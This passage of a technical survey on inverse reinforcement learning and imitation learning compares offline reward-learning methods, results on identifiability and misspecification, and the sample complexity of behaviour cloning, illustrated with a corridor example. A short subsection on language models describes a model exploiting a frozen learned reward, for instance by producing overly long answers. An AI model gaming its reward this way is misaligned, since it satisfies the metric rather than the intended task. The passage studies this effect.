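In another task, a robot with three fingers had to move each fingertip to a target, given a single demonstration. When the starting positions changed, the error was about half as large with the BC-IRL reward as with the AIRL reward (0.006 against 0.012). The advantage was consistent, but the shifts in starting position were small, and neither method's error grew with larger shifts.

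### Making the reward cautious

All these new policies could train in the test environment, but an offline learner has to train in a model of it, which may also be wrong in states without data. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reward extrapolation error" for a learned reward that fails to explain the task correctly in unfamiliar states and misguides the agent there. The paper attributes this error to demonstrations that cover few states, combined with reward networks flexible enough to take almost any value in the rest.

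Their method, CLARE, uses two datasets. One contains expert data, and the other contains more varied data from a less skilled policy, without rewards. The program trains several neural networks on both datasets to predict the next state, and treats a high predicted variance as a sign that the model is unreliable. It then alternates between improving the policy inside this model and updating the reward r to reduce

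L(r) = E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[βr] + a penalty on large rewards,

where E_model is an average over simulated runs of the current policy, E_expert an average over the expert data, and E_data an average over both datasets. The first term lowers the reward in states that the policy reaches in the model, and the second raises it in the expert's states. These two terms are ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The third is new, and its weight β depends on how reliable the model is at each recorded state and action.

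Suppose there are 5,000 expert records and 5,000 from a weaker policy, and the model is unreliable for 1,000 of each. For the unreliable expert records, β is negative and exactly cancels the second term, so they no longer raise the reward. CLARE spreads their weight evenly over all 8,000 reliable records. Each reliable expert record then has a weight of 0.000225, nine times the 0.000025 of a reliable record from the weaker policy. The reward thus encourages the policy to behave like the expert where the model is reliable, and to stay near recorded data in general.

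Yue and colleagues proved a bound on the learner's loss with three terms: the model's error in the states the learner visits, the difference between the learner's simulated behaviour and the recorded expert behaviour, and the sampling error in the expert data. The model's error has the largest factor, 2γ/(1−γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. This is the reason for keeping the policy in states where the model is accurate, even if the expert sometimes visits other states.

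The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include Walker2d and HalfCheetah. When half of 10,000 records came from an expert and half from random actions, CLARE scored 2,874 on Walker2d. The best of the other methods scored 257, and cloning scored 18. Cloning scored 1,666 when all the records came from the expert, so the random data evidently caused the drop. With expert data alone, CLARE scored 4,991 on Walker2d, close to the expert's 5,010, but only 4,975 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 10,749.

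Yue and colleagues also used the learned reward to train a policy in the real simulator instead of the model. Training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward being conservative. This also makes the reward harder to interpret as a preference, because a low value can mean either that the expert avoids a state or only that the model predicts badly there.

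### Keeping caution separate from the reward

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, put the caution in a separate term. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, also learns a model of the environment from mixed data. For each candidate reward r, it finds the policy that maximises

r(s, a) + U(s, a) + the randomness of the policy

over a whole run in the model, where U is negative and grows in size with the model's uncertainty. It then adjusts r to make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible under that policy. In practice, the program alternates single steps of these two updates. Because U has its own term, someone can later remove it or replace it with the penalty for a better model. The two terms are not fully independent, however, since r only has to explain whatever U leaves unexplained.

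The theory requires only that the mixed data cover the states and actions that the expert visits. If the data do so, and rewards are linear in known features, the learned policy is guaranteed to be close to the expert's in those states. This guarantee does not limit the learned reward's error in other states.

The two methods performed very differently in the two sets of experiments. The table's first two columns come from Yue and colleagues, who used equal amounts of expert and medium-quality data. The last three come from Zeng, Li and colleagues, who used 5,000 expert demonstrations and a larger dataset of medium and expert runs to train the model.

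| Task | CLARE (first test) | Cloning (first test) | CLARE (second test) | Cloning (second test) | Offline ML-IRL (second test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,613 | 1,674 | 960 | 2,329 | 4,201 |
| Hopper | 2,135 | 947 | 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,347 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,889 | 2,375 | 623 | 4,472 | 11,231 |

CLARE did better than cloning on all three tasks in the first test but worse on two of them in the second. Zeng, Li and colleagues explain that CLARE's target is a mixture of the expert's behaviour and the behaviour in the other data, so it drifts away from the expert when the other data dominate. This fits CLARE's weighting, which can give much of the weight to a large number of reliable but mediocre records. Still, each method did best in its own developers' tests, and Offline ML-IRL did worse than cloning on Hopper when the model was trained only on medium-quality data.

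Zeng, Li and colleagues also tested whether their rewards transfer. They learned a reward from one dataset, used it to label the records in another, and trained a policy on the labelled records. The results were similar to learning a reward directly from the second dataset. The reward was useful for records it had not been trained on, but both datasets came from the same robot doing the same task with the same physics.

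### Finding a way back to the expert's states

A learner that only has to imitate may not need an accurate reward in unfamiliar states if it can find its way back to familiar ones. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, tested a version of this idea called MILO. It trains a model on data from a weaker policy, and then looks for the policy π that minimises the largest value, over cost functions f, of

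E_model[f(s, a) + b(s, a)] − E_expert[f(s, a)].

Here b penalizes states and actions where several copies of the model disagree. The cost function has the same role as the discriminator in GAIL. It changes as the policy improves, and MILO's final output is the policy, so the cost function doesn't have to work in a new setting.

The researchers gave MILO a million records from weaker policies but very little expert data. For a simulated humanoid, for example, it had 100 expert state-action pairs. MILO came close to the expert's performance on three of five MuJoCo tasks and beat cloning on all five. The researchers then replaced the weaker policies' records with data from even worse policies. The scores below are fractions of the expert's score.

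| Task | Original data | Data from a policy about half as good | Data from random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to coverage, since worse policies visit fewer of the expert's states. They did not measure coverage directly, and a policy's quality is only a rough substitute for it, which may be why Ant and HalfCheetah responded so differently to the same reduction in quality. The overall pattern still fits their theory, which requires the additional data to cover what the expert does but not every possible state.

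Mazes are a harder test because the learner often has to act far from any demonstration. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation*, compared several methods using five expert runs per maze and a larger set of runs towards random goals. Their own method, SRA, trains a model to predict which earlier state and action could have led to a given state. It uses this model to work backwards from the expert's states, generating short routes that lead to them. As the policy becomes more confident in new areas, SRA also generates routes to those areas.

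SRA assigns a reward of 1 to every expert record and 0 to everything else, instead of inferring a reward. It then trains a policy with ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The table compares SRA with the same reward used without the invented routes. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the benchmark's expert.

| Maze | Cloning | CLARE | MILO | Simple reward | Simple reward with invented routes (SRA) |
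|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | −3 | 75 | 65 | 155 |
| Medium | 45 | 34 | 48 | 83 | 147 |
| Large | 16 | 19 | 51 | 108 | 150 |

CLARE and MILO keep the policy near the expert's paths, which does little to help an agent that starts far from them. In the medium and large mazes, even the simple reward without invented routes outperformed both. Shao and colleagues ran CLARE with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original, so its scores may partly reflect that change.

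These results support the main argument for planning, that a learner can recover if it knows a route back. They give much less support to inferring a detailed reward, since the best method didn't use one. In the side room, from which no route leads back, SRA would have no basis for choosing between the two doors, since both would have a reward of 0.

### Demonstrations from an unusual mix of states

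Demonstrations can also misrepresent the situations the learner will face, for example when a teacher concentrates on difficult situations and skips the easy ones. Methods that match the expert's averages then use the wrong averages. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which such methods fail to recover the expert's policy even though the data show the correct action in both states.

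ROIL uses the demonstrations only to learn which action the expert takes in each recorded state, and ignores how often each state appears. It then considers every policy that agrees with those actions and every reward in a given class, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If the data cover all the states and the expert is deterministic, only the expert's policy remains. The calculation is a linear program, which standard software can solve if there aren't too many states and features.

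Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a 40 × 40 grid with known dynamics and up to 10,000 recorded states. A method that matches averages did very well when the states came from the expert's own runs. But it stopped improving with more data when the states came from an agent moving at random and the expert only named the right action in each. ROIL worked in both cases, although it was overcautious with small datasets. Discarding rewards under which the expert would be far from optimal reduced this problem.

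ROIL can still fail when a single state is missing from the demonstrations. Suppose an agent chooses at the start between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step and one that gives −1, and the data include only the good state. ROIL has no record of the expert's choice at the start, so it chooses each option half the time. At γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0, while the expert's is 9. A method that matches the expert's averages would choose correctly, because the expert is always in the good state. ROIL can't use this information because it ignores how often states appear, though ignoring frequencies also protects it when they are misleading.

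### Changing the physics

A reward may also pick up features that happen to accompany good behaviour in one expert's demonstrations. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, try to remove such features by comparing several experts that share a goal. Their method computes the training loss separately for each expert and imagines multiplying the learned reward by a number w. If changing w from 1 would improve the fit for one of the experts, the reward suits that expert less well than it could. The method adds a penalty equal to the squared slope of the loss at w = 1,

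λ‖∂L_e/∂w‖², for each expert e,

where λ sets its strength. This favours features that explain all the experts equally well.

The researchers learned rewards from ten expert runs for each of five MuJoCo tasks. They then changed the robot's body mass, joint range, motor range or friction, and trained a new policy in the altered simulator. When body mass changed, policies trained with AIRL's ordinary reward averaged a score of −3 on Walker2d, and adding the penalty raised this to 4,163. The penalty also raised the average score from 581 to 1,880 on Ant and from 4,452 to 5,108 on Humanoid.

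Part of this improvement doesn't depend on comparing experts. A standard penalty that only makes the reward smoother reached 3,388 on Walker2d and was about as good as the new penalty on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The new penalty had a clearer advantage on Humanoid, where smoothing reduced the score to 1,789. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose λ separately for each task and reported the best-performing settings. Someone with only demonstrations couldn't choose λ this way, because it requires scores under the true reward.

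The experts in these tests differed less than the theory suggests. The method is meant for experts with different preferences or habits, but the researchers created variety by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies. Comparing experts helps only where their behaviour differs. If every expert in the corridor task goes straight down the corridor, none of their demonstrations cover the side room, so comparing them doesn't help there.

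### Rewards from written demonstrations

Experiments with language models can separate errors in the reward from errors in the model of the environment. The state is the text so far, and an action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the end of it, so the learner knows the transitions exactly. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to predict written demonstrations token by token, is behaviour cloning in this setting. Inverse reinforcement learning would instead infer a reward from the demonstrations and train the model to write text that scores well on that reward.

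When transitions are known exactly, the model's error is zero. In the analysis by Zeng, Li and colleagues, the gap between the ideal training objective and the one their program uses is proportional to that error, so the gap would also be zero. But the protection against bad rewards would disappear too, because CLARE's weights, MILO's penalty and the term U in Offline ML-IRL all depend on uncertainty about transitions. Without that uncertainty, CLARE becomes ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and nothing discourages the policy from writing text unlike any demonstration.

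With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations. A demonstration shows one of them, so the learned reward has to score all the others by generalising.

Suppose the demonstrations average 200 words and the model's own answers average 120. Length then helps to distinguish the two, so a method that matches averages gives length a positive weight. This does little harm if the reward keeps changing during training, because the weight falls once the model's answers average more than 200 words. If someone freezes the reward early and trains a new model on it, the weight stays positive, and the highest-scoring answer may be the longest one allowed. The new model would be exploiting an error in the reward, even though the reward correctly ranked the demonstrations above the old model's answers.

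A learned reward can therefore be useful for imitation while it changes along with the policy, but unreliable as a fixed description of what the writers wanted. BC-IRL's obstacle task is a small example outside language, where a new policy trained on the finished reward did much worse. Testing a reward learned from text would require freezing it, training a new model on it, and having people judge the model's answers at several stages of training. If the learned score keeps rising while the judgements get worse, the model is exploiting the reward.

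### Limits of simulated shifts

In all the robot and maze experiments, the researchers knew the true reward and used it to score the policies. They often used the same scores to choose settings. Yue and colleagues, for instance, treat CLARE's degree of caution as a setting to tune for each task. Real users don't have these scores, so a method that works well with the right setting may perform much worse with the one they pick.

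A benchmark also has only one true reward. Two benchmarks based on the corridor task could differ only in which door has the +1. Their demonstrations would be the same, so any method would learn the same reward from both, apart from chance, and could rank the doors correctly in only one. A researcher who ran only that one might conclude that the method generalises well. The robot-arm test has the same limitation. Getting closer to the target is good both inside and outside the training cube, so a reward that extends this pattern will do well, but the test can't show how often such patterns continue in other tasks.

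Suppose there is a glass in the part of the 55 cm cube that the demonstrations never reached. The demonstrations would not show whether the expert would mind knocking it over. BC-IRL's arm might still reach 76% of its targets, and the score would not include the broken glass unless the researchers had chosen to measure it. Changing mass or friction doesn't test this either, because it changes how the robot moves but not its goal.

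Most of the successful transfers also relied on new practice in the changed environment. Such practice carries little risk in a simulator but can be dangerous on a real road.

A more direct test of whether a reward captures the expert's preferences would put the expert in the new situation too. In the corridor task, this means starting the expert in the side room and checking whether the reward learned earlier predicts which door it uses. Repeating this with experts who behave alike in the corridor but choose different doors in the side room would show how much of a method's success came from the demonstrations rather than a lucky assumption.

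## What it costs to assume that the expert never varies

A deterministic expert that always picks the best action never enters the side room by itself, so someone has to put it there. Its choices also show which action it prefers, but not how strongly. And if the learner's model allows only optimal actions, a single mistake by the expert can invalidate the whole inference.

### Which action is best, and by how much

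Suppose the learner knows that taking gives a reward of 1 and that the corridor gives nothing until the prize at its end. If an optimal expert always goes, the learner can infer only that 0.729 times the prize is at least 1, so the prize is at least 1.37. Prizes of 1.5 and 1,500 both fit the demonstrations.

Now let the expert be Boltzmann-rational with a temperature T of 0.05. Going, taking and turning are worth 1.0935, 1 and 0.9, which become 21.87, 20 and 18 after division by T. Exponentiating these numbers and dividing by their total gives 85% for going, 13% for taking and 2% for turning. The total cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the learner can work backwards:

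Q(go) − Q(take) = T × ln(P(go)/P(take)) = 0.05 × ln(0.851/0.131) ≈ 0.0935.

Going is therefore worth 1.0935, and the prize is 1.0935/0.729 = 1.5. Where the deterministic expert gave an inequality, this one gives an equation.

About 18 of 1,000 demonstrations enter the side room, and practically all of them leave by the better door. Comparing turning with taking in the same way shows that the room is worth 0.9, so the better door's reward is 1. The worse door's reward is much harder to estimate, because an expert at this temperature would use that door only about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ visits. If all 18 visits end at the better door, the learner can infer with 95% confidence that the worse door's reward is at least 0.085 lower. That is enough to rank the doors correctly, but not to tell whether the worse door's reward is −1 or 0.5.

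The temperature determines what can be learned from the expert's variation. In the table, the typical error is the standard error of the inferred prize after 1,000 demonstrations, for a learner given T.

| Temperature | Goes | Takes | Turns | Visits to the side room per 1,000 runs | Typical error in the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.006% | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 18 | 0.006 |
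| 0.1 | 65% | 26% | 9% | 94 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 301 | 0.10 |

At T = 0.02 the expert is nearly deterministic, and the learner would need about 16,000 demonstrations to see the side room once. At T = 1 the expert uses the −1 door in 12% of its visits, often enough for the learner to measure how bad that door is. But the expert then chooses between going and taking almost evenly, which makes the prize's value harder to estimate. Varying a little reduces the expert's reward only slightly, by about 0.016 per run at T = 0.05.

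### One slip in a thousand runs

Suppose an expert always chooses to go, but in one of 1,000 runs its hand slips and it turns. A model that allows only optimal actions gives that run a probability of zero under any reward that makes going strictly better than turning. The only rewards left make the two exactly equal, so a single slip prevents the model from inferring that the expert prefers going, despite the other 999 runs.

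The Boltzmann-rational expert's demonstrations contain all three actions, so the same model has to give all three equal value. It infers a prize of 1.37 and a better door worth 1.11, and it doesn't account for the expert choosing "go" six times as often as "take". If an expert occasionally tried every action in every state, the model could fit only rewards under which no choice matters.

Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin doesn't help when the expert's choices vary. Rawat and Rust repeat the criticism that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

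A learner can also use poor performance as evidence about the reward without a model of noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* takes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return and turns it into a linear constraint on the reward. Suppose a second demonstrator in the corridor task always turns and uses the +1 door, and the learner knows that this return is at most 0.2 below the best possible. If the prize is 1.5, the reward for that door must be at least 0.99. The optimal expert's demonstrations had set an upper limit of 1.215 but no lower limit.

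Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of feasible rewards. One of the paper's guarantees holds without a near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the demonstrations cover enough of the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) likewise found that adding sub-optimal experts to an optimal one can greatly reduce the ambiguity. But the limit of 0.2 on the second demonstrator's loss has to be assumed or estimated, and if the actual loss is larger, the constraint can exclude the true reward.

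### What stays open when the expert tries everything

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what an expert's choices reveal if it takes every action in every state with positive probability. Their expert maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the randomness of its choices. Its action probabilities have the same exponential form as before, with λ as the temperature, but the values also include the randomness of later choices. This addition makes no visible difference in the corridor task.

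Their Theorem 1 takes the policy π, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities P as known. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

under which π is the expert's best policy and v gives the value of each state. The learner can read the first term off the demonstrations. The other two contain only v, about which the demonstrations give no information. They amount to potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states.

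To prove this, Cao and colleagues insert f into the equation for the expert's true values V and let g = (V − v)/λ. The result is

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)),

where the outer sum runs over actions. In the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are at most exp(γ × the largest g). So the largest g is at most γ times itself, which means that it can't be positive. By the same argument the smallest g can't be negative, so g is zero everywhere and V = v.

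Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they give only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

The corridor task has five states in which the expert acts: the start, three steps of corridor and the side room. The earlier calculation could find the reward for the prize because it fixed five rewards in advance, setting the reward for taking to 1 and the rewards for going, turning and the first two steps along the corridor to zero. The expert's choices then determined the other three rewards, those for the prize and the two doors. If the expert is optimal and there is no randomness term, its choices reveal much less about the rewards. As Cao and colleagues note, one could give the chosen action in each state any positive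 reward and every other action zero.

If the reward can change over time, one number can be chosen freely for every state at every time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by finding the reward that changes least often. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, keeping each reward for as long as it can explain the policy and then switching to a new one. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes.

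The free numbers are harmless while the task stays the same, but they can matter when the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues proved that watching the same expert in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environment the expert demonstrates in next. Their method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Their framework excludes deterministic experts, because the expert's randomness makes the reward identifiable. One can treat a deterministic expert as having a very low temperature, but the constants in their guarantees then grow.

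### Which wrong assumptions do harm

So far the learner has known how the expert chooses actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked what happens if the learner's model of the expert's behaviour is wrong. They assumed unlimited data, so the learner knows the expert's action probabilities in every state, and any remaining error comes from the model or from ambiguity in the reward.

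They found that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification. Even when it is correct, it doesn't determine how the reward ranks suboptimal policies, such as always taking and always turning in the corridor task.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if the learner only needs to find the best policies. The expert doesn't have to be Boltzmann-rational, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the learner has to rank all policies, the model tolerates only a wrong temperature, and not even a slightly wrong discount factor.

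If the learner assumes T = 0.1 when the expert's temperature is 0.05, it doubles every difference in value. It then values going at 1.187, taking at 1 and turning at 0.8. These values rank the three choices correctly, and also any two policies that mix them. But the differences are too large, and the inferred prize is 1.63 instead of 1.5. This can matter if the task changes. If the corridor were one step longer, going would be worth 0.98, so the expert would usually take, but the learner would value going at 1.07 and go.

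The temperature must also be the same in every state. Suppose the expert chooses carefully at the start, with T = 0.05, but carelessly in the side room, with T = 1, so that it uses the −1 door in 12% of its visits. A learner that assumes T = 0.05 throughout infers that the doors' rewards differ by only 0.1 and that the worse door's reward is 0.9. It still picks the right action in both states. But it ranks a policy that always turns and uses the better door, which is worth 0.9, below one that goes half the time and otherwise turns and uses the worse door. It values that second policy at 0.95, when its true value is 0.10.

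### Measuring how wrong a reward is

These results treat two rewards as either equivalent or not. To measure the size of an error, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance called STARC. For two rewards R₁ and R₂, the calculation is as follows:

1. For each reward, collect all the versions that differ from it by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average.
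2. Take the version with the smallest length, meaning the smallest square root of its sum of squares.
3. Divide that version by its length, unless it is zero. Call the results S₁ and S₂.
4. The distance is ½‖S₁ − S₂‖.

The distance lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a room has three doors, each of which ends the run. Rewards of (1, 0, −1) and (5, 4, 3) have a distance of 0, because subtracting 4 from each reward in the second set gives the first. Rewards of (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) have a distance of 1. Rewards of (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) have the same best door but swap the order of the other two, and their distance is 0.5. An optimal expert would use the first door under both rewards in this last pair, so its demonstrations can't rule out an error of 0.5.

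Skalse and Abate proved that if a behavioural model's policies change continuously with the reward, as the Boltzmann model's do, it cannot guarantee a small error in the inferred reward when the observed policy differs slightly from the model's prediction. However small the difference, for some rewards it causes an error close to the maximum.

This can happen when the expert's preferences are weak. Suppose the doors in the side room give rewards of +0.001 and −0.001. At T = 0.05, the expert uses the better door 51% of the time. If a meaningless habit lowers this by two percentage points, to 49%, the learner infers exactly the opposite reward, at a distance of 1 from the true one.

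If the doors' rewards really differ by so little, the mistake does almost no harm. But an expert with T = 50 would produce the same 51% if the rewards were +1 and −1. A learner that doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether the rewards are nearly equal or the expert is choosing carelessly between very different ones.

### A more favourable result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their worst case is also bad, because with continuous actions, a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the learner's model can still lead the learner to infer a very wrong reward. But this demonstrator has to be biased towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

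They also proved a bound for better-behaved cases. If θ* holds the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones, then on average over datasets

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed policy, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in the reward parameters at a rate of at least κ. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again later. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

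The researchers tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft onto a landing pad, with the pad's position as the unknown reward parameter. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from these runs and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from near-optimal play to the human policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred pad position.

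Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between parameters, since two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible because the learner in the experiments had to find a single number with a clear meaning, which rules out most of the rewards that cause the problems in the general theorem. The favourable result therefore depends on knowing almost everything about the reward beforehand.

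### Errors that are not noise

The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are random and that those losing a lot of reward are rare. Suppose the expert has misremembered the doors and uses the −1 door every time it enters the side room. A Boltzmann learner concludes that this door is the better one, and more demonstrations strengthen that conclusion.

The model can also produce a wrong estimate if the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose a deterministic expert chooses to go in all 1,000 runs, and the learner assumes T = 0.05. An expert that noisy would need a strong preference for going to be so consistent, so the learner concludes with 95% confidence that the prize is at least 1.77, although it is 1.5. The learner still identifies the best action.

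Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people's errors are often systematic, and ask whether a learner could infer the errors along with the reward. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the result, p(R), and many pairs give the same one:

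- A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero.
- A planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The true planner and reward with both reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and always acts against it.

If the planner can be anything, any reward can explain any behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, though it does in the case that Cao and colleagues studied. Preferring simple explanations doesn't necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first two pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of human biases is far more complicated. The learner therefore needs what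 they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake and can't come from behaviour alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

If the learner does know the planner, irrational behaviour can help it infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a learner could infer their rewards. Each bias changed one part of the calculation of an action's value. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and someone with an illusion of control underestimates the role of chance. In random tasks with 10 states and 64 possible rewards, seven of the eight types of irrationality had a setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive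 gains and losses.

They proved that the advantage can be as large as possible. In one example, a person chooses between an action with reward θ, which is always positive, and an action with zero reward. A rational person always picks the first, which reveals nothing about θ, but how often a Boltzmann-rational person picks each action reveals θ exactly.

In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four possible rewards the driver had. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching it removed less than 1% of the learner's uncertainty. A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and watching it removed about half of the uncertainty.

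These gains depend on the learner using the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. An approximate model often did better than that. Knowing the type of bias helped even if the learner had its strength wrong. For short-sighted people, modelling a somewhat different kind of short-sightedness also helped. However, all the people in these tests were simulated, and each had one bias from a known list.

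More recent work tries to learn about the biases themselves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people pay attention to when they plan. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and allows it to improve with practice. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticizes work on imperfect demonstrators for tending to treat mistakes as temporary exploration that more data will correct. Confirmation bias, which makes people learn more from good news than from bad, may persist with more data, and the paper asks whether behaviour can reveal such a bias at all.

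## Whether a random or error-prone expert is harder to copy

Variation in an expert's choices can help a learner infer a reward, but it makes the task harder for a learner that only copies. One visit to a state shows what a deterministic expert does there. If the expert chooses at random, the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action, and these estimates improve slowly.

The reason an expert's behavior varies also matters. Suppose an expert in the corridor task goes in 950 of 1,000 recordings and turns in 50. The same recordings could come from an expert who sometimes turns on purpose, in which case a faithful copy should turn 5% of the time, or from one who turned by mistake, in which case the learner should always go.

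### What randomness costs

In the three-state task with 100 steps and no exit from C, an expert that tosses a coin in A earns 99 if it goes to B and nothing if it goes to C, or 49.5 on average. A learner that copies the observed frequencies after n demonstrations typically misestimates the probability of choosing B by 0.5/√n. Its average reward therefore differs from the expert's by about 49.5/√n, which is 5 units after 100 demonstrations and 0.5 after 10,000. The learner can't just always choose B, because it doesn't know which state gives the reward.

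Foster and colleagues proved that log-loss cloning has this rate in general, provided that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants, the loss is at most

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Apart from the factor ln(n), the second term is their bound for a deterministic expert. The first term shrinks only as 1/√n, and its size depends on how much the values of the expert's actions vary:

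σ² = Σ E[(V(s) − Q(s, a))²].

The sum runs over the H steps of an episode, V(s) is the value of the state under the expert's policy, and Q(s, a) is the value of the action the expert took. In the coin-toss example, Q is 99 or 0 and V is 49.5, so σ is 49.5, matching the direct calculation. A deterministic expert has σ = 0, and so does an expert that chooses at random between equally good actions.

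In the corridor task, σ computed with discounted rewards is about 0.04 for a Boltzmann-rational expert at a temperature of 0.05 and about 0.36 at a temperature of 1. Inferring the prize also worked better at the lower temperature, so a little randomness can help with learning the reward while making imitation only slightly harder.

The proof for deterministic experts used the probability that the learner and expert ever disagree during a run. That doesn't work here, because a stochastic expert often chooses different actions in the same state. Foster and colleagues instead add up, over a run, how far each action's value lies above or below the expert's average in that state. Under the expert's policy, this total has mean zero and variance σ². If the learner's runs are distributed almost like the expert's, the mean under the learner's policy differs from zero by at most about σ times the Hellinger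 distance between the two distributions. The square of that distance shrinks as 1/n.

### Long episodes and recoverable choices

Foster and colleagues also showed that σ is never larger than R, the limit on a run's total reward. If R is fixed, the episode length has no direct effect. But if every step can give a reward of 1, σ can be of order H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows as H². In the coin-toss example, reaching a typical error of 1 unit takes about 2,450 demonstrations at H = 100 and about 9,900 at H = 200. With a deterministic expert and shared parameters, the number grows only linearly with H.

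No other method can avoid this in general. For any σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues constructed a task with three states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner loses at least a constant times σ/√n with probability at least 1/8. This bound also applies to online learners. In the coin-toss example, asking the expert what to do in A gives the learner only one more toss. An expert that could provide its probabilities, as a language model can, would help more.

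The number of demonstrations needed again grows linearly with episode length if no single action matters much. This condition resembles recoverability but limits differences in both directions, so no action's value may be more than μ̃ above or below the expert's average in that state. Actions much better than average matter because a learner that takes them slightly too rarely loses a lot. Under this condition σ² is at most μ̃²H, so if μ̃ stays fixed as episodes get longer, about H ln|Π|/ε² demonstrations are enough for a loss of ε. For instance, if C had an exit to B and the expert always took it at once, the two choices in A would be worth 99 and 98, and σ would fall from 49.5 to 0.5.

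### Average loss and typical loss

The learner in the coin-toss example is as likely to choose B too often as too rarely. Over many datasets the gains cancel the losses, and on average it earns exactly as much as the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues used this cancellation to obtain a much faster rate for tasks with few states. Their learner, MIMIC-EMP, reproduces the recorded action frequencies for each state and time step, and acts uniformly at random where it has no record. Averaged over datasets, its loss after N demonstrations is at most of order |S|H² ln(N)/N, where |S| is the number of states, even if the expert is stochastic. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible worst-case rate even for a deterministic expert.

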